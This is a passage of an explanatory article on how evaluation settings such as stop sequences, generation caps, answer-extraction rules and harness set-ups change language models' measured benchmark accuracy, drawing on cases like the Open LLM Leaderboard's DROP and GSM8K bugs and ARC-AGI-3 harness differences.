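# How stop sequences, answer extraction and sample counts change measured accuracy, and why prompting methods should be compared at equal budgets

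## From a model's text to an accuracy score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well a language model, a program that continues a piece of text, does arithmetic, recalls facts or understands a passage. The main result is usually accuracy, the share of questions the model got right. Developers quote accuracy when they release a model, and researchers quote it when they argue that one way of asking a model questions works better than another.

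A prompting method is a procedure for getting answers from a fixed model by changing the wording of the request, the number of requests, or the way a program combines the outputs. Part of the difference between two methods' scores often comes from scoring settings or sample counts rather than from the methods themselves. Software has to cut off the model's text, pick out an answer and mark it, and the settings for each step can favour one method over another. Methods also differ in how many responses they draw per question, and since more samples can raise accuracy, a method may score higher simply because it draws more of them.

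### Tokens, prompts and sampling

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often a single token, while a rare word is often several. The input text is called the prompt. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, the token's probability at temperature *T* is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06, and at *T* = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. As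 *T* approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which is why many programs label greedy decoding "temperature 0".

Greedy decoding should give the same text on every run, but only if the underlying arithmetic is identical. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the attention backend, the code for one of a model's core calculations, and got different text on 39 to 55% of prompts. Sampling varies the text deliberately, so that a model can be given the same question many times and its responses compared.

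A few-shot prompt puts several solved examples before the question, while a zero-shot prompt has none. The examples show the model what format to answer in, but they influence much more than format. Verma tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with the same five examples in five different orders. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%, and the examples' natural order gave the lowest score. Five orders on one model are too few to estimate the typical size of the effect, but they show that "five-shot" is an incomplete description of a prompt.

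Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. A prompt can elicit it with worked examples or a request to go step by step, and many recent models produce it unprompted. It makes responses longer and fills them with intermediate results, so a scoring program has to find the final answer among them.

Four benchmarks recur in these experiments. GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school arithmetic word problems in its test set, each with a number for an answer. MATH-500 has 500 problems from school mathematics competitions, whose answers may be plain numbers, fractions or algebraic expressions. MMLU has multiple-choice questions with four options in 57 subjects, from law to physics. DROP's questions are about a passage of text and often require counting or subtraction, and the answers are numbers, dates or short phrases. The form of the answer matters more here than the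 subject, because a letter from A to D is easy to check, while one half can be written as 1/2, 0.5 or typesetting code such as `\frac{1}{2}`.

### The steps from prompt to score

A question in the style of GSM8K might read, "A baker makes 24 rolls, sells 15 before noon and then bakes 9 more. How many rolls does the baker have?" The reference answer, which is stored with the benchmark, is 18.

The evaluation software, or harness, first puts the question into a prompt and passes it to the model. Suppose the model then generates this response, which any reader would mark correct: "At noon the baker has 24 − 15 = 9 rolls. Then 9 + 9 = 18. The answer is 18 rolls, twice as many as at noon, when there were 9."

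A response ends when the model produces a special end token, as it does here, or when the harness stops it. The harness can use a stop sequence, a string that halts generation as soon as the model produces it, or a generation cap, the largest number of new tokens allowed in one response. Stopping the model before it has finished is called truncation. A cap of 15 tokens would have cut off the baker's response around the first subtraction, and no later step could have recovered the 18.

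The next step is answer extraction, in which a rule or a second model picks the final answer out of the text. One common rule takes the number that follows the words "the answer is". In the baker example, it returns 18. Another rule takes the last number in the response, and it returns 9. If the response had ended "so the baker has 18", the last-number rule would have been right and the phrase rule would have found no answer. Such differences can persist over a whole benchmark. Verma scored the same set of GSM8K outputs at anything from 54.59% to 90.37%, depending on the rule.

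The grader then compares the extracted answer with the reference. The simplest method is exact match, which gives credit only if the two strings are identical. Most graders first strip commas, units or trailing zeros from the strings. If the extraction rule had copied out "18 rolls", exact match without this step would have marked the correct answer wrong because the reference was "18".

A method that draws several responses per question has to combine them. Self-consistency, also known as majority voting, returns the most common final answer. The vote counts extracted answers, so extraction errors can affect the result. Suppose the model answers the baker's question correctly five times, but three responses end with a remark about the 9 rolls at noon. The last-number rule extracts 9 from those three, so 9 wins the vote three to two.

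Finally, the harness averages over questions, counting each right answer as 1 and each wrong one as 0. A single GSM8K question changes the score by about 0.08 percentage points. The score also has random error from the choice of questions. For a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 1.3 points with 1,319 questions and 2 points with 500. Using more questions reduces this random error, but it doesn't correct the error from a rule that misreads one method's answers in the same way on every question.

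Multiple-choice benchmarks allow a shortcut past most of these steps. Instead of letting the model write, the harness can look up the probability the model gives each answer letter at a certain position and take the highest. Verma tried both methods with Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions. Generating text and reading off the letter gave 77.2% with no examples and 75.2% with five. Comparing the probabilities of the options after a plain five-example prompt gave 75.8%. When Verma wrapped the prompt in the model's chat format and compared probabilities at the first position of the reply, the score fell to 21.1%, slightly below random guessing, because the chat format did not reliably put the letter there. On two other models, the gap between generating and this kind of probability scoring was 12.6 points and 1.6 points, so adding a fixed correction would not repair such scores.

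The inference engine, the program that runs the model, can also change measured accuracy. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues, who changed only the engine and held the weights, prompts, decoding, numerical precision and hardware fixed. Across five engines, one reasoning model's GSM8K accuracy differed by up to 16.6 points.

### How marking errors distort a comparison

A little algebra shows when such errors matter for a comparison. Let *a* be the share of responses that state the right answer. Let *r* be the chance that the harness recovers a right answer and credits it, and *f* the chance that a wrong response gets credit anyway. Every response either states the right answer or does not, so

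measured accuracy = *a*·*r* + (1 − *a*)·*f*.

*r* covers both extraction and grading. If extraction succeeds on 95% of right responses and the grader accepts 97% of what extraction passes on, *r* is about 0.92. False credit, *f*, is easy to produce. If the baker's response had concluded "the answer is 9 rolls, not 18", the last-number rule would have extracted 18 and the grader would have marked a wrong response right. Truncation instead lowers *a*, because a response that breaks off before its answer never states one. Lucky guesses count fully towards *a*, so it doesn't measure reasoning alone.

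Two equally good prompting methods, both with *a* = 0.70 and *f* = 0, can get different measured scores. If the first produces short, uniform final lines and the harness credits 98% of its right answers, it scores 0.70 × 0.98 = 68.6%. If the second produces looser prose and the harness credits 85%, it scores 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5%. The 9.1-point gap is several times the standard error on GSM8K, but none of it comes from a difference in reasoning.

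The measured scores can also rank the methods in the wrong order. If the second method is actually better, with *a* = 0.75, its score rises only to 63.8%, still almost five points below the first method's. It would have to state the right answer about 81% of the time to match the first method's score.

If both methods have the same scoring error, the measured difference between them is (*a*₁ − *a*₂)(*r* − *f*), where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are their true accuracies, *r* is the fraction of right answers that get credit, and *f* is the fraction of wrong answers that do. The error shrinks the true difference by a constant factor but can't change its sign as long as *r* is greater than *f*. For example, with *r* = 0.85 and *f* = 0, true accuracies of 70% and 75% are measured as 59.5% and 63.75%. Both figures are too low to quote as the model's ability, but the better method still leads, by 4.25 points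 instead of 5.

So a harness can be poor at measuring a model and still adequate for ranking two methods, provided that its errors do not depend on the form of the methods' outputs. But prompting methods change that form. A request for the bare number yields a bare number, while a request for a chain of thought yields a paragraph containing several numbers, perhaps followed by a check of the result. Verma insists on using the same extraction code when comparing models. This is a sensible precaution when comparing methods too, but it does not guarantee the same *r* for both. A last-number rule might be nearly perfect on the bare numbers and miss one right answer in ten in the paragraphs.

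### The set-up still matters for the strongest models

Much of the evidence above comes from small open models on benchmarks that are several years old, so it may not apply to the strongest systems. ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of whether they still have the problem. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. The score depends on both what the model completed and how many actions it needed.

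ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, lists a score of 100.00%, dated 17 November 2026, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in its *Results* table. That run used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the same model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up.

The two set-ups differ in how much of its earlier work the model can use. On the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saved, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The "Provider Adapter" harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

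ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives fuller results for the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard harness it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the effort level. With the adapter it scored at least 96.7% at every level. The adapter runs were also cheaper, so extra spending does not explain the gap. At the highest effort, the standard run scored 62.7% and cost $26,098, while the adapter run scored 98.6% and cost $17,332.

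The choice of set-up can also change which model scores higher. In ARC Prize's table, GPT-6.2 scores 100.00% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.72%, presumably also with an adapter. On the standard harness, according to Faisal's figures, Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 81.2% to 70.3%.

In terms of the formula, this is a change in *a*, because a model that keeps its reasoning between moves plays better than one that loses it. Neither score comes from misreading an answer, so the ARC-AGI-3 case is harder to settle than the baker's rolls, where one of the two marks was a mistake. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* recounts that OpenAI, whose earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official harness, argued that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up along with the model. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* adds that commercial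 developers tune their harnesses to each model's features anyway. ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things, one how models compare under the same minimal conditions and the other how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. It now publishes both scores with the condition labelled. That seems right, but it only helps readers who check the labels before comparing scores.

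## When generation ends: stop sequences and length limits

On ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, the rule that decides when a model stops writing can matter as much as the disputed setting on ARC-AGI-3, which was how much of its own reasoning a model could keep between moves.

### How a response ends

After each new token, the inference engine checks whether the response is finished. It normally stops at the end-of-sequence token, which models learn to put at the end of a text. It also stops if the response contains a stop string or has reached the generation cap.

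The check for stop strings works on characters, not tokens. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, searches the newly decoded text for each stop string and cuts the text where it finds one. The stop string "." therefore matches the decimal point in 12.25 as well as the full stop at the end of a sentence. By default, vLLM also leaves the stop string out of the returned text, so a reader can't tell from the text alone what ended a response that breaks off mid-thought.

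Engines therefore also return a stop reason. In vLLM, the `stop_reason` field holds the string or token that ended generation, according to a reply in the forum thread *How can I determine which specific stop token triggered the termination?* Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, returns "length" when a response hits the cap. These fields are useful only if the harness saves them. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, had records from before their software stored a stop reason, so they retokenized the old outputs and counted any that came within eight tokens of the cap as truncated.

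Default length limits can also cut responses short. If a researcher calls vLLM directly without setting a limit, each response ends after 16 tokens, roughly a dozen words. Fireworks AI's default is about 2,000 tokens, which is plenty for a short answer but often too few for a model that reasons at length.

### Stopping too early and running on

The baker's response from earlier begins "At noon the baker has 24 − 15 = 9 rolls." With "." as a stop string, generation ends at that period. The last-number rule extracts 9, and the harness marks the response wrong, although the model would have reached the right answer if generation had continued.

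The opposite error occurs when there is no suitable stop string. A model that has learned only to continue text may well carry on the series of solved examples in a few-shot prompt. For example, after writing "The answer is 18 rolls." it might start a new question about a farmer with 40 hens, and the last-number rule would then extract a number from that question instead of 18. Researchers use stop strings mainly to prevent this.

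Only the second error, running on too long, can be repaired from stored text. The right answer is still in the file, and a script can cut the text at the proper place and score it again in seconds. If a response stopped too early, the missing text was never generated, so someone has to run the model again or have it continue from the fragment. When in doubt, it is safer to let the model write too much and trim afterwards, though the extra tokens cost money.

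### The full stop in DROP

In late 2023, both errors affected Hugging Face's public *Open LLM Leaderboard* at once. The leaderboard ranked open models on a common set of benchmarks, using the evaluation harness of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Three weeks after Hugging Face added the DROP benchmark, the large majority of models scored below 10 out of 100 on it, including models that did well on all the other benchmarks.

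The score was F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Precision is the share of the response's words that occur in the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the response, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An exactly correct one-word answer scores 1. If the model adds nine irrelevant words, precision drops to 0.1 and F1 to 0.18.

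Hugging Face first found a fault in the normalization, the clean-up that the grader applies to the reference answer and the model's output before comparing them. In one example the reference was 10, and the model wrote 10, then a blank line, then "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". The clean-up split text at spaces but not at line breaks, so it treated "10", the blank line and "Passage" as one unit. The next step rewrote numbers in a standard form, which turned the reference into "10.0" but left the model's unit unchanged because the whole unit wasn't a number. A later step separated the words, but the grader then compared "10" with "10.0", found no match and gave the correct answer no credit.

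This didn't explain all of the low scores. The Zeno team, which makes a tool for inspecting model outputs, examined the results of five models and found that none had got a single decimal answer right, and that strong models that wrote long outputs scored worse than weaker ones. Both patterns pointed to the stop string, which was a full stop ("."). An answer of 12.25 was cut to 12. A model that had learned the layout of the few-shot examples gave its answer without a full stop, left a blank line and began inventing the next passage, continuing until it wrote a full stop. Models that imitated the examples better therefore produced more irrelevant text. The line break straight after the answer also triggered the normalization fault.

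Hugging Face tried to repair the scores without rerunning any model. It cut each stored output at its first line break and recomputed F1. The new DROP scores agreed well with the models' results on other benchmarks, which is encouraging but indirect evidence that they were right. The repair could not restore digits already lost after a decimal point. Hugging Face argued that this was at least fair because the problem affected every model, but models that would have got more decimals right lost more points.

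A proper correction required new runs. In 10% of cases, the reference answer was a decimal and the output began correctly but was cut off at the decimal point. Of the remaining outputs, 40% ended in a number that the stop string might have interrupted. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to re-run more than half of the examples, including those with normalization failures. The full leaderboard update had already taken eight years of GPU time, a large part of it on DROP. There was also no correct version to run, because EleutherAI's harness had followed the official DROP code very closely. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard until someone wrote a new version.

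### The colon in GSM8K

The same leaderboard had a similar problem with GSM8K, but this time it kept the benchmark. The harness stopped generation at "Question", "Question:" or a bare ":". The few-shot prompt labelled its questions and answers with colons, so the bare colon was presumably meant to stop a model that had started another question. It also stopped generation when a colon appeared in the middle of a solution.

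In the forum thread *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*, a user gives the example of a problem about finding the average of three typing speeds. The model calculated the third speed as 57 words per minute and wrote, "To find the average, we add the three speeds and divide by 3:". In an unrestricted run, it continued with (47 + 52 + 57) / 3 = 52, which is correct. On the leaderboard, the response ended at the colon and counted as wrong.

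The size of the effect varied widely between models. In *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*, ArkaAbacus removed the colon from the list of stop sequences and reran two models. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rose from 85.8% to 90.9%, and Smaug-Llama-3-70B, which the company Abacus.AI had trained further from the same model, rose from 67.8% to 88.9%. The further training had appeared to lower accuracy by 18 points, but the gap was only 2 points once the colon was removed. The corrected code is in Abacus.AI's own repository, so the complaint came from an interested party, but anyone could see the cut-off solutions in the stored outputs.

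Hugging Face's maintainers knew about the problem and said it tended to affect more verbose models. They had frozen the harness a year earlier to give every model the same conditions, and they expected the advantages and disadvantages to balance out over the whole ranking. They also had more than 6,000 models on the board and not enough computing power to rerun them all. The practical argument is good, because changing the rule for new models alone would have made the old scores useless for comparison. The argument about balance is weaker. A rule that penalizes wordy solutions penalizes a verbose model every time it writes one, so the error doesn't average out within GSM8K, and there is no particular reason to expect another benchmark to offset it.

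### Which prompts a stop string penalizes

The problem is worse when comparing prompting methods than when comparing models, because a prompt can instruct the model to produce the character that stops generation. Suppose a researcher compares two prompts on GSM8K with ":" still on the stop list. One asks for only the number, and the other asks for step-by-step reasoning with a last line of the form "Answer: 18". The first prompt is safe, but under the second, a response that gets through its reasoning without a colon will still end immediately before the 18. This format is common, and Yang and colleagues asked for an "Answer:" line in their experiments. If a prompt told the model to label its steps "Step 1:", "Step 2:", the response would end before the content of the first step.

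Different stop strings cut off different kinds of answers. A full stop penalizes answers that contain decimals or are written in whole sentences. A line break doesn't affect a one-line answer, but it cuts off a chain of thought after the first line, so the stop string that improved many DROP scores would badly hurt accuracy on a prompt that asks for reasoning. Few-shot prompts reduce the problem somewhat, because the model tends to copy the punctuation of the worked examples. A zero-shot prompt has no examples to copy, and models trained for conversation often use colons and lists, which can trigger a stop string early.

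None of this shows up as a parsing error. In the formula for measured accuracy, the stop string lowers *a*, the share of responses that state the right answer, for only one of the two methods. A researcher who checks only the extraction rule will miss the problem, because the rule works correctly on the truncated text.

Code benchmarks need stop strings for a different reason, which is that a model often finishes the requested function and then writes another one or adds print statements. HumanEval, a set of Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021, gives the model the first line and description of a function and runs tests on the completed code. The original set-up ended generation at any new line that began with `class`, `def`, `#`, `if` or `print`. Lines inside the function start with spaces, so they don't match. This works for a model that continues the code as given. But if a model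 puts a helper function after the main one, the helper is cut off and the program crashes. A chat model that opens with a sentence of explanation and then writes out the whole function also fails, because generation stops at the function's `def` line.

### What evaluation tools use in 2026

In EleutherAI's harness, each benchmark sets its own stop strings (`until`) and length limit (`max_gen_toks`), according to the *Task Configuration Reference*. The GSM8K task no longer uses the bare colon as a stop string. To know what ended a response, a reader therefore needs both the task's configuration file and the software version. EleutherAI's *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* warns that a line break written in single quotes, `'\n'`, is read as a literal backslash followed by the letter n. That string almost never occurs in a response, so the model keeps generating past the line break where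 the file appears to stop it. The line break should be in double quotes, `"\n"`.

EleutherAI's *Releases* records that version 0.4.0 of its evaluation harness sometimes cut generations off too early because of a bug in handling stop sequences, and that version 0.4.1 fixed the bug. A later change made the harness always treat the end-of-sequence token as a stop. In 2025 EleutherAI added an option to remove a model's reasoning before scoring, according to the notes to its *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026).

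That option reflects a change in how models generate text. Reasoning models write a long block of working, which special markers separate from the final answer, and any stop string made of ordinary punctuation would end the response during the working. NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models*, the guide to its NeMo Evaluator software, sets no stop strings in its examples. It relies on a cap of 32,768 tokens for reasoning and answer together, compared with 1,024 for a simpler task with reasoning switched off. The software also counts how many responses began reasoning and how many finished it. In the guide's sample output, 2,860 of 3,672 responses contained reasoning and all 2,860 completed it, so the cap was high enough for the reasoning to finish. vLLM now lets users set a separate limit on the reasoning, and it can end a response early if the model starts repeating itself.

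### How much the cap can change a score

Verma measured the effect of the length cap with everything else fixed. Qwen3-8B answered all 1,319 GSM8K test questions at seven caps, using greedy decoding and the same prompts and extraction rule each time.

| Cap (new tokens) | Accuracy (%) | Responses truncated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 1.36 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.27 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 4.85 | 99.1 |
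| 256 | 51.55 | 59.2 |
| 512 | 92.04 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 93.18 | 0.2 |

Almost all of the rise in accuracy comes between 128 and 512 tokens, where most of this model's solutions end. Accuracy improves little beyond 512, and Verma treats 1,024 as the plateau. Where the plateau falls depends on the model, prompt and benchmark. A prompt that produces solutions twice as long would need a higher cap, and with a 256-token cap it would look far worse than a terse prompt only because its solutions are longer.

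The truncation rate is a warning sign, but it doesn't show how much the cap lowered accuracy. At 256 tokens only 40.8% of responses finished, yet 51.55% counted as correct. Even if every finished response was right, more than 10 points must have come from truncated ones, most likely because the model had already written the answer and was still adding text when it reached the cap. In the last row, going from 512 to 1,024 tokens let another 2.8% of responses finish and raised accuracy by 1.14 points, so only about four in ten of those responses can have changed from wrong to right, compared with an overall success rate above 90%. Hard questions seem to produce a disproportionate share of long responses, so a researcher can't assume that truncated responses would have done as well as the rest.

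Reasoning models reach the cap much sooner. In a separate run, Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode with a total cap of 256 tokens. On average, the reasoning used all 256 tokens and the answers had zero. Accuracy was 8.4%. Since no response reached an answer, the responses marked correct must have been scored on numbers that the extraction rule found in the unfinished reasoning. Verma warns against comparing this figure with a non-thinking run at the same cap, because the two runs don't leave the same room for an answer.

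Hidden reasoning makes the problem harder to notice. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models a graduate economics exam, started with a limit of 8,000 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro's internal reasoning counted against that limit, so the same limit left different models different amounts of space for their visible answers. The full study used a limit of 32,000. The paper points out that a low limit saves nothing on a model that finishes in 700 tokens, since the provider charges only for what the model generates. A low limit saves money only by cutting off longer responses, some of which would have ended in a correct answer.

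Even very high caps don't prevent all truncation. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, seventeen responses from Qwen models used all 32,768 tokens on reasoning and gave no answer. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, used a similar cap. One model reached it on 13% of evaluations and another on 8%, while most models reached it on 1% or less.

### Forcing an answer

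A researcher can also interrupt a model at the cap and make it answer. The harness adds the marker that closes the reasoning and a request for a final answer, then lets the model write a few more tokens. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) scores the same model with and without this step. "Natural" accuracy counts a response with unfinished reasoning as wrong. For "forced" accuracy, the model gets a chance to answer after each response that reached the cap, and the other responses are left unchanged.

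With Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 and a cap of 2,560 tokens, natural accuracy was 35.89% and forced accuracy was 80.77%. This was a single run with four responses per problem, but a gap of almost 45 points is far too large to be noise. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, forced accuracy reached 95.73%. The low cap therefore appears to have lowered accuracy by about 60 points, of which roughly 45 came from problems the model could have answered correctly if asked and 15 from problems that needed more reasoning.

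Another measurement by Brown and colleagues makes the large first share less surprising. They stopped recorded reasoning at many points and asked for an answer at each. In 87.8% of the Qwen3-4B responses, the model reached a correct answer early and kept it. It typically reached that answer about a fifth of the way through and spent the rest of the response checking and restating it.

The choice between the two measures can determine which method scores higher. Brown and colleagues trained the model to stop reasoning once its answer had settled. At a cap of 16,384 tokens, the trained model scored higher than the original on natural accuracy (94.38% to 93.89%) but lower on forced accuracy (94.73% to 95.23%). Both differences are small, and the uncertainty range for the forced-accuracy difference includes zero. The reversal occurs because, as Brown and colleagues point out, the trained model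 finished within the cap more often, and forcing an answer removes that advantage.

### Whether a truncated response is a failure

Researchers disagree about what a missing answer means, and some treat it as a measurement error. Verma's companion book, *What Broke & Why* (2026), calls a score with many truncated responses an artifact of the token budget and tells readers to raise the cap and measure again. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) excludes such responses to avoid penalizing models that write at length. This is reasonable because some of the limits came from the 8 GB graphics card used in the experiment, which is unrelated to a model's logic.

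In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view and call truncation "a first-class failure mode". They gave nine models 178 real requests from scientists. Each model worked as an agent, running code and searching the web over many steps. Three language models, two of which were also among the nine, judged the results. Of the 1,602 runs, 258 broke off. Those runs averaged 2.18 out of 10, against 6.73 for the rest, and none produced work that a majority of judges thought would have satisfied the scientist.

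Differences in context window, the total text a model can handle at once, don't seem to explain why some models ran out of room on K-Bench more often than others. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 both had a window of 1,048,576 tokens, but Gemini never ran out, while Muse Spark did on 52.8% of its runs. The judges marked Muse Spark for flailing with its tools in 30.5% of assessments, compared with 5.1% across all models. Brueckner and colleagues say that leaving out the truncated runs would raise the scores of the weakest systems. However, they ran each task only once and used the same stock harness for all the models. A harness that condensed old material during the run, like the adapter for ARC-AGI-3, might have let more runs finish.

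A more public version of the argument began with Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move. Their performance began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

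Critics replied that the lists were too long. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, which at even five tokens a move is more than 160,000 tokens, more than the models of the time could write in one response. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several of the same models for a short program that would print the fifteen-disk solution, and they wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The test was preliminary, and it changed the task. The recursive solution is a textbook exercise, and a model that can produce it may still be unable to carry out thousands of moves without an error.

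Apple's researchers answered that the failures came too early for length to be the cause. Eight disks need only 255 moves, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. With ten disks, it came within the first hundred or so of about a thousand moves. They also dropped all puzzles above twelve disks. Length could still cause early failures if the model predicts that the full list won't fit and abandons the attempt long before the limit, which *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes as a widely held explanation. That could account for a response that trails off or offers a summary, but it is a poor explanation for a wrong move in a list of 255.

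A follow-up, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), tested eight disks or fewer with a limit of 30,000 tokens, which was enough for the lengths Apple had reported. It concluded that token limits were not the main constraint. Both sides therefore seem to be right about different sizes. A score of zero at fifteen disks mostly reflects the requirement to write out the list of moves, while the errors at eight disks came from the models rather than the test format.

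When an experimenter sets a token limit for convenience and users of the model would not face it, truncated responses cause measurement error. But a model that repeats itself until it reaches any practical limit has a fault of its own. A single run is often not enough to distinguish these cases, but a second run at a higher limit helps. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) started with a limit of 2,048 tokens and reran truncated responses at limits of up to 6,144. In the last round, 515 of 577 attempts finished. Afterwards, 185 of 8,640 responses, about 2%, were still incomplete, so they could change overall accuracy by at most about 2 points, however they were scored.

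When more truncation than that remains, the evaluation needs a rule for scoring it. *Seeking in Space* (2026) scores truncated responses as unanswered, but excludes a model from the ranking in any setting where over 15% of its responses are truncated. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) instead splits accuracy into two numbers, the share of responses that finish and the accuracy of those that do, which multiply to give the overall score. On a logic benchmark with 32,768 tokens for prompt and response together, o4-mini scored 76% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75%. Kaiser and colleagues found that Gemini was usually right when it finished and lost most of its points by reaching the token limit, so a higher limit would probably separate the two scores.

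Accuracy on finished responses can mislead on its own, however, because two methods rarely finish the same questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) accepts a comparison between thinking and non-thinking runs only if both produce answers at similar rates. Yang and colleagues' results show why. They compared two ways of training a small model from a larger one on geometry problems, with responses capped at 1,536 tokens. After training on 2,101 problems, the first method scored 47.8% and finished 76% of its responses, while the second scored 41.1% and finished 64%. Dividing accuracy by completion rate puts the second method slightly ahead, at about 64% to 63%. Yet on the problems that both methods finished, the second was 4 points behind. It had looked better only because its unfinished responses were mostly on hard problems, so excluding them made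 its test easier.

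## Reading the answer out of the text

Once a response is complete, the harness still has to extract the answer from it. Every extraction rule works better on some ways of writing a response than on others.

### Rules that match a pattern

Most extraction rules search the text for a pattern. The table applies five common rules to responses to the question about the baker. Every response gives the right answer, 18, but the rule beside it fails to extract that answer.

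| Rule | What it takes | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | The first number in the text | "24 − 15 = 9, and 9 + 9 = 18." | 24 |
| Last number | The last number in the text | "18 rolls, twice the 9 left at noon." | 9 |
| Fixed marker | The number after a set string, such as `####` | "The answer is 18." | Nothing |
| Boxed expression | The contents of the typesetting command `\boxed{}` | "`\boxed{9}` at noon, so 18 in the end." | 9 |
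| Phrase match | The first number after "the answer is" | "The answer is not 9 but 18." | 9 |

The prompt affects how often these failures occur. The first-number rule is reasonable if the prompt asks for a bare number but nearly useless on a chain of thought. The `####` marker comes from GSM8K, whose worked solutions end with it. A few-shot prompt containing those solutions shows the model the marker, but a zero-shot prompt doesn't unless the researcher adds an instruction to use it.

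Developers often try several rules in order. For questions with numerical answers, *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) looks first for a boxed number, then for a phrase such as "the answer is", then for a number at the end, and finally for the last number anywhere. It searches only the text after the model's reasoning block, which excludes most intermediate results. This order is sensible, but the same code can apply different rules to two prompting methods, because responses with a boxed answer get the most reliable rule while loose prose often gets the last-number rule.

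### Identical text, different scores

The cleanest way to measure a rule's effect is to score the same saved responses under different rules. Verma did this with Qwen3-8B's responses to the 1,319 GSM8K questions. The model scored 90.37% (1,192 correct) under the last-number rule and 87.87% (1,159) under the `####` rule. It scored only 54.59% (720) under a looser rule, which looked for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign and used the last number if it found none of these.

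The `####` rule missed final answers that did not appear at the marker. The loose rule's patterns matched intermediate arithmetic as well as final answers. The last-number rule did best here, but that result depends on how this model ends its solutions.

The 87.87% is lower than the 92.04% from Verma's experiment on generation caps, which used strict scoring with the same model and the same 512-token cap. The difference is about 55 right answers. A third run gave 91.96%. All three runs used the same questions, engine version and greedy decoding, so the gap must have another cause, which might be a difference in the prompt or in the code of the strict rule. Even the last-number rule reached only 90.37% on the saved responses, which suggests that the model's text was different too. The comparison between the three rules is still sound because it used a single set of responses, but the 87.87%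 shouldn't be plotted on the same curve as the results for different caps.

Changing the rule can also change which model appears better. *AuditKIT* (2026) compares three models on labeling 100 short texts as positive or negative. When the harness compared the whole output with the label, Llama-3.1-8B scored 93%, Qwen2.5-14B scored 90% and Llama-2-13B scored 58%. When a pattern rule extracted the label from the same outputs, Llama-2-13B was competitive with the other two, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant.

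Answers are harder to extract from models that reason at length. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested five extraction rules on five open reasoning models. On MMLU, a strict phrase rule ranked Qwen3-8B above the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, while a broader phrase rule put Qwen3-14B first. In one response, the model boxed the text of an option instead of its letter. The strict rule extracted no answer, and a rule that took the last single capital letter returned a C that was a unit of measurement.

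The GSM8K results varied even more. With the flexible rule from EleutherAI's harness, DeepSeek's R1-Qwen3-8B scored 85.1% and Qwen3-32B scored 33.3%. With the broader phrase rule, the scores were 83.4% and 89.6%. Changing the rule turned the smaller model's 52-point lead into a six-point deficit, although its own score fell by less than two points.

### The answer prompt behind "Let's think step by step"

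How answers are extracted can matter a lot when prompting methods differ. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question made models reason before answering, without any worked examples. The reasoning had no fixed format, so they used a second prompt to get the answer.

In the first call, the model received the question and "Let's think step by step", and wrote its reasoning. In the second, it received the question, that reasoning and an unfinished sentence to complete, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". A program then took the first number, capital letter, or "yes" or "no" in the completion. In the baseline, the model skipped the reasoning and completed a similar sentence, "The answer (arabic numerals) is".

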